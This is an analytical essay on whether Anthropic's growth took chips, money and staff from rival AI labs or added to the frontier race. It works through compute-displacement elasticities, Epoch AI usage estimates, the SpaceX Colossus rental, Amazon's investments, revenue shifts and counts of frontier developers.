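For much of 2025, companies that rented out chips had spare stock and competed for customers. By March 2026 SemiAnalysis found it nearly impossible to rent Nvidia's main data-centre chips for any length of time, and customers had already booked everything due to come online before August or September. The firm attributed the shortage of new chips to limited supply from TSMC's most advanced production lines, known as N3, and of several kinds of memory. Contract prices for two common kinds of memory were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had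 risen, and some data-centre operators responded by delaying or abandoning projects.

Electricity and local approval also limit supply. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* warned investors that a company can have a contract for capacity that still lacks power or a permit. So more chips would not always have added usable computing power, and more data centres would not have helped without memory to put in them.

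### How much other buyers give up

When a new lab starts buying chips, its orders push up the price. At the higher price, suppliers produce more chips and other buyers buy fewer. All of the new lab's chips come from that extra production or from the chips other buyers give up, and the split depends on how strongly suppliers and other buyers respond to the price.

Economists measure such reactions with elasticities. The elasticity of supply, e_s, is the percentage by which suppliers increase output when the price rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of demand, e_d, is the percentage by which existing buyers cut their purchases after the same rise. (Economists often give it a minus sign, but only its size matters here.)

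Let Q be the number of chips sold before the newcomer arrives, x the much smaller number it buys, and p the proportional rise in price that its purchase causes. Then:

- suppliers produce an extra e_s × p × Q chips;
- other buyers give up e_d × p × Q chips;
- the two amounts must add up to x, so p = x / (Q × (e_s + e_d));
- the fraction of x that comes from other buyers is therefore e_d / (e_s + e_d).

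For example, a newcomer might want to buy 1 percent of the chips on the market when the elasticity of demand, e_d, is 0.8. If suppliers can barely expand and the elasticity of supply, e_s, is 0.2, the price has to rise by 1 percent. Suppliers then produce 0.2 percent more and other buyers buy 0.8 percent less, so 80 percent of the newcomer's chips come from other buyers. If suppliers can expand easily and e_s is 2, the price rises by only 0.36 percent, and that share falls to about 29 percent.

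These elasticities are illustrative, not measured. The lower supply elasticity suits an order for delivery within months, when factories are already at full capacity, and the higher one suits an order placed years ahead. If suppliers could not make any extra chips, e_s would be 0 and other buyers would give up as many chips as the new lab bought, whatever their own elasticity.

"Other buyers" includes everyone who uses AI chips, and most of them are not in the race. Compute displacement is therefore smaller than this fraction. If *r* is the share of the given-up chips that frontier rivals would have used, then:

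compute displacement = *r* × e_d / (e_s + e_d)

### Who uses the world's AI chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that the five best-resourced labs probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent. The rest probably went to smaller model developers, businesses running open-weight models, and uses such as video generation, robotics, biology and Facebook's recommendation systems.

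The group described those figures as more tentative than its usual work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) revised them that September. Each range in the table is a 90 percent interval, so under Epoch AI's model the true figure has a 90 percent chance of falling inside it.

| Lab | Computing power in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
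| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges are wide because only OpenAI has published its capacity over several years, in gigawatts of electrical power. The figure for Anthropic depends heavily on a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. A single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, which gives that figure some independent support. Epoch AI has good estimates of how much capacity Google and Meta own, but had to guess how much of it their frontier labs get. DeepMind's share of Google's chips could be from a third to two thirds.

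The central estimates for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies had sold roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, but some were still in boxes or half-built data centres. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the five labs used 38 percent of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running, and the labs used 51 percent. The five labs therefore probably used less than half of the running chips, but this is not certain.

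Anthropic's four rivals in the table together had about 4.9 million chips. That is 33 percent of the running chips Anthropic was not using if installation takes one quarter, and 46 percent if it takes two. If every buyer cuts back in proportion to its use, *r* equals these percentages. With e_d at 0.8, rivals would lose the following amounts for each unit Anthropic adds.

| Rivals' share of the chips given up | Supply hard to expand (e_s = 0.2) | Supply easy to expand (e_s = 2) |
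|---|---|---|
| 33 percent | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 46 percent | 0.37 | 0.13 |

Chinese developers are missing from this calculation, but export controls keep them largely out of the market for the best chips.

All four results are far below 1. Even with a fixed chip supply, compute displacement would be only 0.33 to 0.46, because more than half of the new lab's chips would come from users outside the race. A lab can therefore enlarge the race without any increase in the chip supply, for example by taking chips away from advertising. Even if the race's total number of chips were fixed, an extra lab could still raise the risk, because the same chips would be split among more competitors.

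### Which buyers cut back first

The table is based on the assumption that frontier labs react to higher prices as other buyers do. They probably react less, because they have more money and more to lose. SemiAnalysis estimated that customers get value worth five to ten times what they spend on AI tools, which would let labs pay much more for chips before their customers leave.

Suppose, for example, that rivals use a third of the other chips and have an elasticity of only 0.3, while everyone else has an elasticity of 1.05. The average elasticity is still 0.8, but rivals now account for only an eighth of the chips given up. Compute displacement therefore falls to 0.10 when supply is hard to expand and to less than 0.04 when it is easy to expand.

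A new lab's chips may come from its rivals, because few customers other than large labs want 48,000 of the newest chips in one building. If Anthropic gets a cluster of that size, it would probably otherwise have gone to another frontier developer or a cloud company serving one. Google also has to choose between renting chips to Anthropic, renting them to somebody else and giving them to DeepMind.

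But a lab that is outbid for chips looks for them elsewhere and outbids a smaller buyer. SemiAnalysis saw this happen in early 2026, when large labs began taking shorter contracts to supplement their big clusters. They also renewed their leases on older chips, which would otherwise have come back onto the market. Customers who cannot pay the new price end up without chips. A rival may therefore lose a cluster to a new lab and still have nearly as much computing power some months later as it would have had otherwise.

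The value of *r* is also rising. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's grew nearly sixfold in 2025, from about 209,000 H100-equivalents, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled. Epoch AI calculated that if the two labs began with 20 percent of the total and kept quadrupling each year while the total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five.

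A new lab arriving then would find few chips that its rivals weren't already using. With *r* at 0.8 and supply hard to expand, each unit of compute it obtained would leave its rivals with 0.64 units less. The displacement of rivals' compute was presumably tiny when Anthropic was a start-up with $124 million, is modest now, and could be large by 2030. Epoch AI doubts that growth on this scale can continue, since it would soon require spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year.

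### The Colossus 1 rental

In one case, the chips came from a competitor. Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX in May 2026. xAI had used the cluster for its Grok models, and it has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. By the December 2025 estimates, that was a quarter of the compute Anthropic already had and nearly half of xAI's. The deal required no new chips, so if xAI would otherwise have used all of Colossus 1, rivals lost as much compute as Anthropic gained, and the deal's compute displacement was 1.

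The true figure is probably lower, because xAI was having trouble using the site. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays linking Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than ten miles away. The data centre also had an ageing network and mixed chip generations, whereas SpaceX's newer sites use one generation throughout. xAI had already moved its training to one of these newer sites, Colossus 2. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* calls the rental a way to earn money from dormant capacity.

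Whether xAI counted as a frontier rival is also open to dispute. In Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick argues that a company trying to stay at the frontier does not give up computing power. But xAI was still competing, and planned to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what it had at the end of 2025.

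Whether a new lab's chips come from its rivals depends less on who used them before than on who would have used them next. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX told American regulators that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or go to SpaceX's own models. SpaceX had a motive to say this, because it was arguing that it did not depend on Anthropic and so did not have to publish the contracts. Still, it had no trouble finding other customers. According to Wccftech, Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for the equivalent of 110,000 Nvidia chips, and Reflection, a smaller developer, agreed to pay $150 million a month.

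If Anthropic had not taken over Colossus 1, xAI, Google or a company well behind the frontier might have used it. If each would have used a third, the two frontier rivals, xAI and Google, lost 200,000 of its 300,000 H100-equivalents, and compute displacement was 0.67. That is much higher than the market-wide estimates, as one would expect when a lab takes over a large working data centre during a shortage.

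Anthropic's later deals with SpaceX may have set xAI back more than the first one did. By June the rental covered about 325,000 chips across both Colossus sites for $1.25 billion a month. By October Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered everything. According to a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026), xAI was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, so it had an obvious use for the chips there.

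But the rent also helps SpaceX, which owns xAI, buy more chips. Anthropic supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is about $5 billion. SpaceX can spend the money on data centres and later keep them for xAI. It can also use the 90-day exit clause to reclaim the chips it has rented out, once the fixed periods end in January and March 2027. Musk wrote in May that "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back" (quoted in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors). A rival that rents out chips this year may therefore have more of them in 2028 than if it had never rented to Anthropic.

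### What rental prices show

If labs' orders take chips from other users, rental prices should rise, and in 2026 they did. Epoch AI reported in May that hourly chip rental prices had risen about 30 percent that year, and thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. SemiAnalysis, which tracks one-year contracts for the H100, found that the price rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, or nearly 40 percent. Before the shortage, most people in the industry had expected the H100 to become much cheaper as newer chips arrived.

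If the price elasticity of demand (e_d) is 0.8, a 30 percent price rise would lead other buyers to rent about 19 percent less than they would have at the old price. They may still have rented more than the year before, because their demand was growing.

The two labs caused only part of the rise in prices. More expensive memory and servers also contributed, as did surging demand for image and video generation and for open-weight models. Only Anthropic's share of the increase bears on compute displacement, and that share is smaller than the two labs' combined share.

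Rental prices for newer and older chips have also diverged. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, compared median advertised prices for short-term rental in October 2024 and November 2026. The hourly price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest group of chips and from $1.35 to $1.60 for the group that includes the H100, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older chips. The mix of chips on offer changes from month to month, which probably exaggerates the increase for the newest group. Even so, the shortage seems to have been worst for the newest chips. Frontier labs want those most, so rivals may bear more of the loss there than the average for all chips would suggest.

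### Whether large orders create more chips

Defenders of a new lab can reply that its orders lead suppliers to build data centres and factories they would not otherwise build, so rivals lose little. Anthropic's orders lend this some support, because they are large and most of the capacity did not exist when Anthropic ordered it. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists more than 0.3 gigawatts from Colossus 1, up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, with nearly 1 gigawatt of new capacity due by the end of 2026, and another 5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom, starting in 2027.

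Long contracts help pay for the construction. A cloud company with a five-year tenant can borrow against the rent, and SemiAnalysis found that lenders offer good terms on such loans. Anthropic's guaranteed payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft give those suppliers some assurance that expansion will be profitable. Anthropic has also begun to arrange its own data centres. Partners will find the land and power, and Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five-year leases, according to Forlini.

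Amazon's Trainium chips are perhaps the clearest example of a new lab's demand adding to the supply of chips. By early 2026 Amazon had deployed 1.4 million second-generation chips, and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Anthropic was using more than half of that capacity. Without Anthropic, its largest outside customer, Amazon would probably have ordered fewer.

But Trainium chips need advanced production lines and high-bandwidth memory, as Nvidia's and Google's chips do. If Amazon had ordered fewer, manufacturers could have sold some of that capacity to Nvidia, and OpenAI might have ended up with the resulting chips. A new data centre adds to the world's computing power only if its chips would not otherwise have been made. When memory is the scarcest input, the response of memory factories determines e_s, however quickly builders can finish data centres.

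Fast growth in supply also doesn't show that suppliers would build much more for one more customer. Two researchers quoted in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run language models was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. Suppliers falling behind that quickly may already be expanding as fast as they can. If one large customer disappeared, they might build just as much and have a shorter queue.

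Spending in early 2026 fits this account. Over the first quarter, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, far more than it had planned for. The big cloud companies' capital spending that quarter was $156.1 billion, almost exactly the $155.1 billion that Epoch AI had projected in February. So a surge in demand that few people had foreseen did not noticeably raise investment in the same quarter. This is weak evidence about the longer run, because a data centre takes more than three months to order and build, and the cloud companies had already planned for some of the growth in demand.

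The supply response should be stronger for chips due years from now. Anthropic has agreed to buy Google-designed chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion, which gives memory makers and TSMC time to add production lines. Musk expects SpaceX to have at least 13 gigawatts running by the end of 2027 and says Anthropic may want another 10, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts, so Musk's forecast deserves some caution. But if SpaceX builds even half of that, many of the chips in Anthropic's later contracts will have been made after it signed.

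The reply is awkward for anyone who also uses the replacement argument. The more chips exist only because Anthropic ordered them, the less its rivals have lost and the more computing power Anthropic has added to the race. A defender can't claim that the same chip was made only because the lab ordered it and would otherwise have gone to a less careful developer.

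## Whether money and staff would have gone to another lab

A lab needs money from investors and customers to buy chips, and staff who know how to use them. That money and those staff could in principle have gone to a rival.

Anthropic raised $704 million in its first two funding rounds, and no rival lab clearly lost much of that money as a result. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, reportedly held a $500 million stake. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. Jaan Tallinn, who led the first round, was worried about AI risk. Without Anthropic, investors like these might have funded safety research elsewhere or something unrelated to AI.

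### Amazon's choice in 2023

Amazon stood to gain a good deal commercially from investing in Anthropic. In September 2023 it agreed to invest up to $4 billion, starting with $1.25 billion. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in AI startup Anthropic* (2023) that Anthropic would move most of its software to Amazon's data centres and train its models on Amazon's own chips. Much of the press described Amazon as scrambling to catch up with Microsoft and Google, although Fortune (2023) pointed out that it was still by far the largest cloud provider.

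Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about the deal in the thread *Amazon to invest up to USD4 billion in Anthropic*. One assumed that Amazon would otherwise have given billions to a company with no interest in alignment. On that assumption, the commenter reasoned, Anthropic was levying a "tax" on commercial enthusiasm for AI and spending the proceeds on safety. The commenter roughly guessed that the tax was 50 percent.

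If half of Amazon's $4 billion pays for safety work, the other $2 billion makes models more capable. The deal then takes money out of the race only if more than $2 billion would otherwise have gone to another developer. If only 10 percent pays for safety work, that threshold rises to $3.6 billion. The less a lab spends on safety, the more the case for it depends on the claim that its funding would otherwise have gone to another developer.

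The reply that Amazon had no other lab to fund is partly convincing. OpenAI was tied to Microsoft, and DeepMind belonged to Google. That left start-ups such as xAI and Inflection AI. One commenter thought these might have started only because Anthropic's split from OpenAI had intensified the race. Inflection would also have been a poor substitute, since Microsoft hired most of its staff six months after the Amazon deal.

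The commenters were considering different destinations for the money, and these would have had different effects.

- **A rival lab.** Another developer would have gained roughly what Anthropic gained, and the replacement argument would hold for this money.
- **An in-house effort.** Amazon would itself have become lab E, the less careful newcomer, provided it could build a competitive model.
- **Something other than frontier AI.** Amazon has warehouses, deliveries and an ordinary cloud business to spend on. In this case the deal added money to the race.

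In 2023, the last two seem more likely than the first. By 2026, Amazon had a rival to Anthropic that it was willing to fund. It agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and, two months later, up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, according to daily.dev's *Amazon puts up to 25 billion more into Anthropic*. Anthropic received $5 billion of the new money immediately, which brought Amazon's total investment in the company to $13 billion. The rest depended on commercial milestones.

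Amazon's investments in both labs give each side of the forum dispute some support. They confirm that Amazon would back a lab other than Anthropic, but also that Anthropic's presence didn't stop it from doing so. Funding one lab did not reduce Amazon's funding for the other dollar for dollar. Anthropic also promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over the following decade, so Amazon was partly paying to secure a customer, which it could do with several labs at once.

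### Amazon builds its own model

Another forum participant wrote in 2023 that it seemed better for large technology companies to work with existing frontier labs than to poach researchers and create a new in-house competitor that cared less about risk. The participant thought how much better depended on whether Amazon could succeed, since it was "not exactly at the frontier". Someone else considered it almost certain that Amazon and Apple would eventually join the race by buying a company or reorganising their own teams.

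On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model it had built for coding and office work. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with other models on software tasks that came from its own businesses and were not in Ergo's training data.

| Model | Software tasks solved (percent) | Score on very long tasks (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.3 | 60.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.8 | 44.9 |
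| Amazon Ergo | 65.4 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.3 | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.8 | 5.7 |

Ergo beat the previous generation of closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic but was well behind the current one, especially on long tasks. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, it scored slightly higher than Opus 5.5. Amazon is therefore at or near the frontier, depending on the test.

Investing in Anthropic may have kept Amazon from building its own models for a while, because a cloud company that can sell Claude has less need to build a rival to it. If so, the displacement fraction (*d*) for Amazon's money was above zero in 2023 and has been falling since, because Amazon now builds competing models while still supporting Anthropic.

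Amazon's reasons for releasing Ergo complicate this account. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that, according to Amazon, customers wanted a model from the company, particularly an open-weight one from an American provider. Anthropic does not sell open-weight models, so Ergo may have met a demand that Claude would not have met anyway. A model from late 2026 also does not show what Amazon could have built in 2023, because Amazon has since had three more years of other labs' progress to learn from.

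### Customers now pay most of the bills

Mowshowitz calculated from Anthropic's October filing that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors. Customers paid for most of its growth, so by 2026 whether it took money from other labs depends largely on where those customers would otherwise have spent it.

Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in its amended filing of 2 November, up from $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Operating expenses were $17.5 billion. The result was an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company mainly blamed the high price of computing power bought at short notice.

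The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge that took no cash from the business. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and it had to record a loss as those shares became more valuable. The same kind of charge made up $94 billion of its $104 billion net loss over the first nine months of the year, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

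Anthropic had also committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The company can cover the $70 billion due within 12 months, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It will need much more revenue or new investors to pay the rest.

### Taken from rivals or new to the market

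Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimates in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* that business spending on using AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year. Part of this is API spending, where a company pays each time its own software calls a model. Anthropic's share of API spending rose from 40 to 55 percent and OpenAI's from 27 to 31 percent, while Google's fell from 21 to 9 percent.

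If API spending grew as fast as the whole market, every $100 of it became $540, and Anthropic's part grew from $40 to $297. At its old 40 percent share, Anthropic would have reached $216. So about $81 of its $257 growth, or just under a third, came from taking market share from Google and smaller suppliers, and the rest came from the market's growth.

Menlo also estimates that 55 percent of the additional AI spending came from new budgets and the rest from existing software or labour budgets. The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software* also reports that companies are moving money from traditional software to AI labs. Menlo concludes that AI is "far from being a zero-sum game".

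That may be true of AI and the wider economy, but it does not show how much Anthropic took from other labs. A company that spends its first AI budget on Claude has not left OpenAI, but it might well have chosen OpenAI if Claude had not existed. New demand counts against the replacement argument only if it would have appeared later, or not at all, without Anthropic.

Without Anthropic, some of the money probably would have come later. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, traffic from AI agents tripled in the week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Agent traffic overtook human traffic in early February, after new releases from both Anthropic and OpenAI. A rival with a comparable product was therefore perhaps a few months behind. Demand for agents might have come months later without Anthropic, and in a market growing more than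 fivefold a year, that would have delayed a lot of spending.

Many of Anthropic's customers could move quickly to OpenAI, its closest rival, because they already have accounts with both. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the corporate-card company Ramp, tracks what American businesses on its platform pay for. In October 2026, 44.8 percent of them paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI and 56.8 percent paid for some AI product (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). At least 28.6 percent must therefore have paid both, which is nearly two thirds of Anthropic's customers in the sample. These figures count businesses equally, but 1 percent of businesses supply 80 percent of the two labs' revenue, so they don't show how much revenue could move.

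Consumers also switch providers. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes research on American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The four providers kept only 20 to 45 percent of their paying customers from one year to the next, and switching increased around major releases. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter because Anthropic's models were relatively less useful for a time.

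If Anthropic closed now, rivals would probably pick up most of its revenue within a year. They might not get all of it, because OpenAI and Google could charge more with one fewer competitor, and some customers would then use less AI. Competition has lowered prices, and price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters.

### The people who left OpenAI

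Staff followed a different course from money. In 2021 almost none of Anthropic's money came from a rival, but its most important people did.

At least eight of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors had moved to Anthropic by the end of that year. Besides the scaling-laws researchers, they included Benjamin Mann, who had worked on GPT-3's training, and Jack Clark, who had run OpenAI's policy work. Chris Olah, who left at the same time, had pioneered research into what happens inside neural networks.

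OpenAI therefore lost roughly what Anthropic gained. The loss was serious but not crippling, because OpenAI kept most of the GPT-3 authors and released ChatGPT less than two years later. If Anthropic's founders had stayed, they would have strengthened OpenAI. In that sense Anthropic did displace another developer's work, but this gives little support to the claim that a new and less careful lab would have appeared without Anthropic, since its founders were the people best placed to start one.

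### Hiring a frontier team

One forum participant asked in 2023 what would stop a new company from hiring people away from the leading labs. Meta came close to testing this in 2025. It invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Several OpenAI researchers joined the new group, including Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and became the group's chief scientist.

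By 2025, a rich enough company could assemble an experienced team in a few months. In 2021, there were far fewer experienced people to hire, and no company was offering as much money. Meta also already had the chips, which a start-up would have had to obtain.

Researchers had been moving to Anthropic at the same time. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was nearly eleven to one. These ratios exaggerate Anthropic's appeal, because a young company that is hiring fast will attract more people than it loses. They do show that some of its staff would otherwise have been working for its closest competitors, but not how many. Anthropic has also hired thousands of people in sales, operations and other jobs unrelated to training models.

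xAI, which lost all eleven of Musk's co-founders, is a warning against treating founding teams as irreplaceable. Kharazian found that the share of Ramp's businesses paying SpaceX's AI division rose by 2.2 percentage points in October, to 6.3 percent, and thought it could become "the next Anthropic". He credited a coding product, a popular agent and an immense advantage in computing power. Winning customers is easier than leading the field in research, but the company had at least replaced enough people to compete.

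A shortage of staff may matter even less as AI takes over more of the work. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. A lab short of engineers can increasingly make up for it with computing power. But the few people who choose which experiments to run may become more valuable, since each can direct more work.

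### Researchers who came for the mission

Some people who join a safety-motivated lab would not have worked on frontier models anywhere else. If they help train those models, they add to the race without taking staff away from a rival.

The best-known personal accounts describe different routes to Anthropic. Jan Leike had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people. He resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. His move took a safety researcher from a rival. Joe Carlsmith and Holden Karnofsky came from Open Philanthropy, which is not a frontier developer, and neither took a job training larger models.

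People who publicly explain why they chose a lab tend to work on safety or policy. Engineers who make training runs faster matter more to the pace of the race, but they seldom publish their reasons. An engineer who cared about safety but also wanted to build large models might have gone to Google DeepMind. One with more doubts might have stayed at a university until a lab with Anthropic's reputation made frontier work seem respectable, which is one of the side effects Jonathan Glover described.

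The mission seems to affect who stays. When Meta was recruiting in 2025, Dario Amodei said that it had hired fewer people from Anthropic than from other labs, and that some of his staff would not talk to Mark Zuckerberg. Amodei had an interest in saying this, but SignalFire's figures gave him some support: 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67 percent at OpenAI. Anthropic also matches its employees' donations to charity, and this matching accounted for $2 billion of its costs in the third quarter of 2026. Staff who give away that much may be harder to tempt with a larger salary, although the large rise in the value of their shares was a good reason to stay whether or not they cared about the mission.

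Anthropic could answer much of this from its own records, because recruiters usually learn which other offers a candidate is considering. If most of its engineers turned down OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, rivals lost nearly as many people as Anthropic gained. If many had no other offer from a frontier lab, or had refused to consider one, Anthropic brought new people into the race.

The table gives a rough judgement of how much of Anthropic's money and technical staff would have gone to other frontier developers if Anthropic had not existed. The entries for staff after 2022 are the least certain.

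| Period | Money | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | Very little; the main backers were not choosing between frontier labs | Most of the founding team, at OpenAI |
| 2023–24 | Some; Amazon had few strong labs to fund and might have spent more on its own models | Many experienced researchers, but fewer of those who came from outside the field |
| 2025–26 | Most of the revenue, some of it months later; less of the investment, since Amazon backed both Anthropic and OpenAI | Probably most engineers, because rivals were competing hard to hire them |

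## The number of frontier developers over time

The fixed-slot model predicts that the number of frontier developers stays steady, with each arrival matched by a departure or a failed rival. The additive model predicts that the number rises by one after each successful founding.

### A rule for counting

Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score per model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale is arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024.

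In the counts below, which use Epoch AI's scores, a developer is within six months of the frontier if its best released model scores at least as high as the best model anyone had released six months earlier. The same rule applies for three and twelve months.

| Date | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1: OpenAI | 1: OpenAI | About 6: also Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, 01.AI |
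| End of 2024 | 1: OpenAI | 6: also Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Microsoft, xAI | 9: also Alibaba, Meta, Mistral |
| End of 2025 | 2: OpenAI, Google | 3: also Anthropic | 8: also xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai |
| End of July 2026 | 2: Anthropic, OpenAI | 3: also Moonshot | 11: also Google, DeepSeek, Meta, xAI, Alibaba, Z.ai, Thinking Machines, MiniMax |

Mistral is French, Thinking Machines is American, and 01.AI, Moonshot and MiniMax are Chinese. The index has no score for the model behind the first ChatGPT, so the twelve-month figure for 2023 is approximate and uses the score of a slightly later version.

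The counts can support either model, depending on the cut-off. With a three-month cut-off, the frontier had one developer in 2023 and two in 2026, which looks like a nearly fixed number of places. With a twelve-month cut-off, the number almost doubled. With a six-month cut-off, it rose to six and then fell to three.

Small differences in score also change which developers count as frontier developers. At the end of 2025 Anthropic missed the three-month cut-off by 0.03 points, far less than the uncertainty in its best model's score, for which Epoch AI's 90 percent interval ran from 148.0 to 152.7. In July 2026 Google missed the six-month cut-off by half a point. Alibaba would have met the same cut-off two days later, when it released Qwen 3.8 Max. Microsoft qualified in 2024 only through Phi-4, which few people would consider enough to make it a frontier developer. Phi-4 is a small model trained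 with about a thirtieth of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Epoch AI also recalculates every score when it adds new results. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 points in the May 2026 data and 152.6 in the August data, a drop equal to about two months of progress at the recent pace.

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google met the strictest test, holding first place on the index, between GPT-4's release and July 2026. GPT-4 led for about a year, and Epoch AI found that no later model had led for much more than three months. The lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. In nearly half of those changes, one OpenAI model replaced another.

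### Before 2023

The index has no scores for models from 2019 to 2022, so counting developers in those years requires another measure. Epoch AI has estimated the computing power used to train many of these models, and a developer can count as near the frontier if it used at least a tenth as much as the largest training run to date.

| End of year | Largest training run | Developers within a factor of ten |
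|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No comparable estimates | Unknown |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 1: OpenAI |
| 2021 | Gopher (DeepMind) | 3: DeepMind, Google, OpenAI |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, about equal | 5: OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Meta, BigScience |

BigScience was a research collaboration led by the company Hugging Face. Google and DeepMind count separately here, although they had the same owner. They merged their AI labs in 2023. These figures are probably too low, since the estimates don't cover every large model of the time. Anthropic is missing from the 2022 row because it had not released the first Claude, which it trained that spring. If a new lab first affects the race by alarming its competitors or hiring their staff, a count based on released models will put its arrival too late.

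The 2022 count of five developers also can't be compared directly with the 2023 count of one. Meta and BigScience had trained models on a large scale, but GPT-4 was far more capable than anything they had released.

### How many months behind each lab has been

In early 2026 a forum post used the same index to estimate how far each lab had trailed the frontier. The author fitted a straight line, rising about 15 points a year, to the best scores since April 2024 and converted each lab's distance below that line into months.

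| Lab | Closest to the frontier (months behind) | Furthest from it (months behind) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.6 ahead | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.6 ahead | 7.2 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 11.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| Alibaba | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| Mistral | 4.6 | 17.8 |
| Meta | 5.0 | 19.5 |

These ranges depend a good deal on release schedules. A lab falls another month behind for every month it releases nothing, and the gap then shrinks in a day when it releases a new model. Meta is the extreme case. Just before it released Muse Spark in April 2026, its best model scored below one that OpenAI had released almost 19 months earlier. The day after, Meta was less than five months behind.

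The straight line also makes some developers look further behind than they were. A fitted line can run above every existing model, so that even the leader trails it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model on Epoch AI's index when it came out in June 2024, yet the post never puts Anthropic less than 1.2 months behind. The post also puts Meta five months behind at its best, in July 2024, but the first model to outscore Meta's Llama 3.1 had come out only 33 days before it. A direct comparison therefore gives a gap of about one month.

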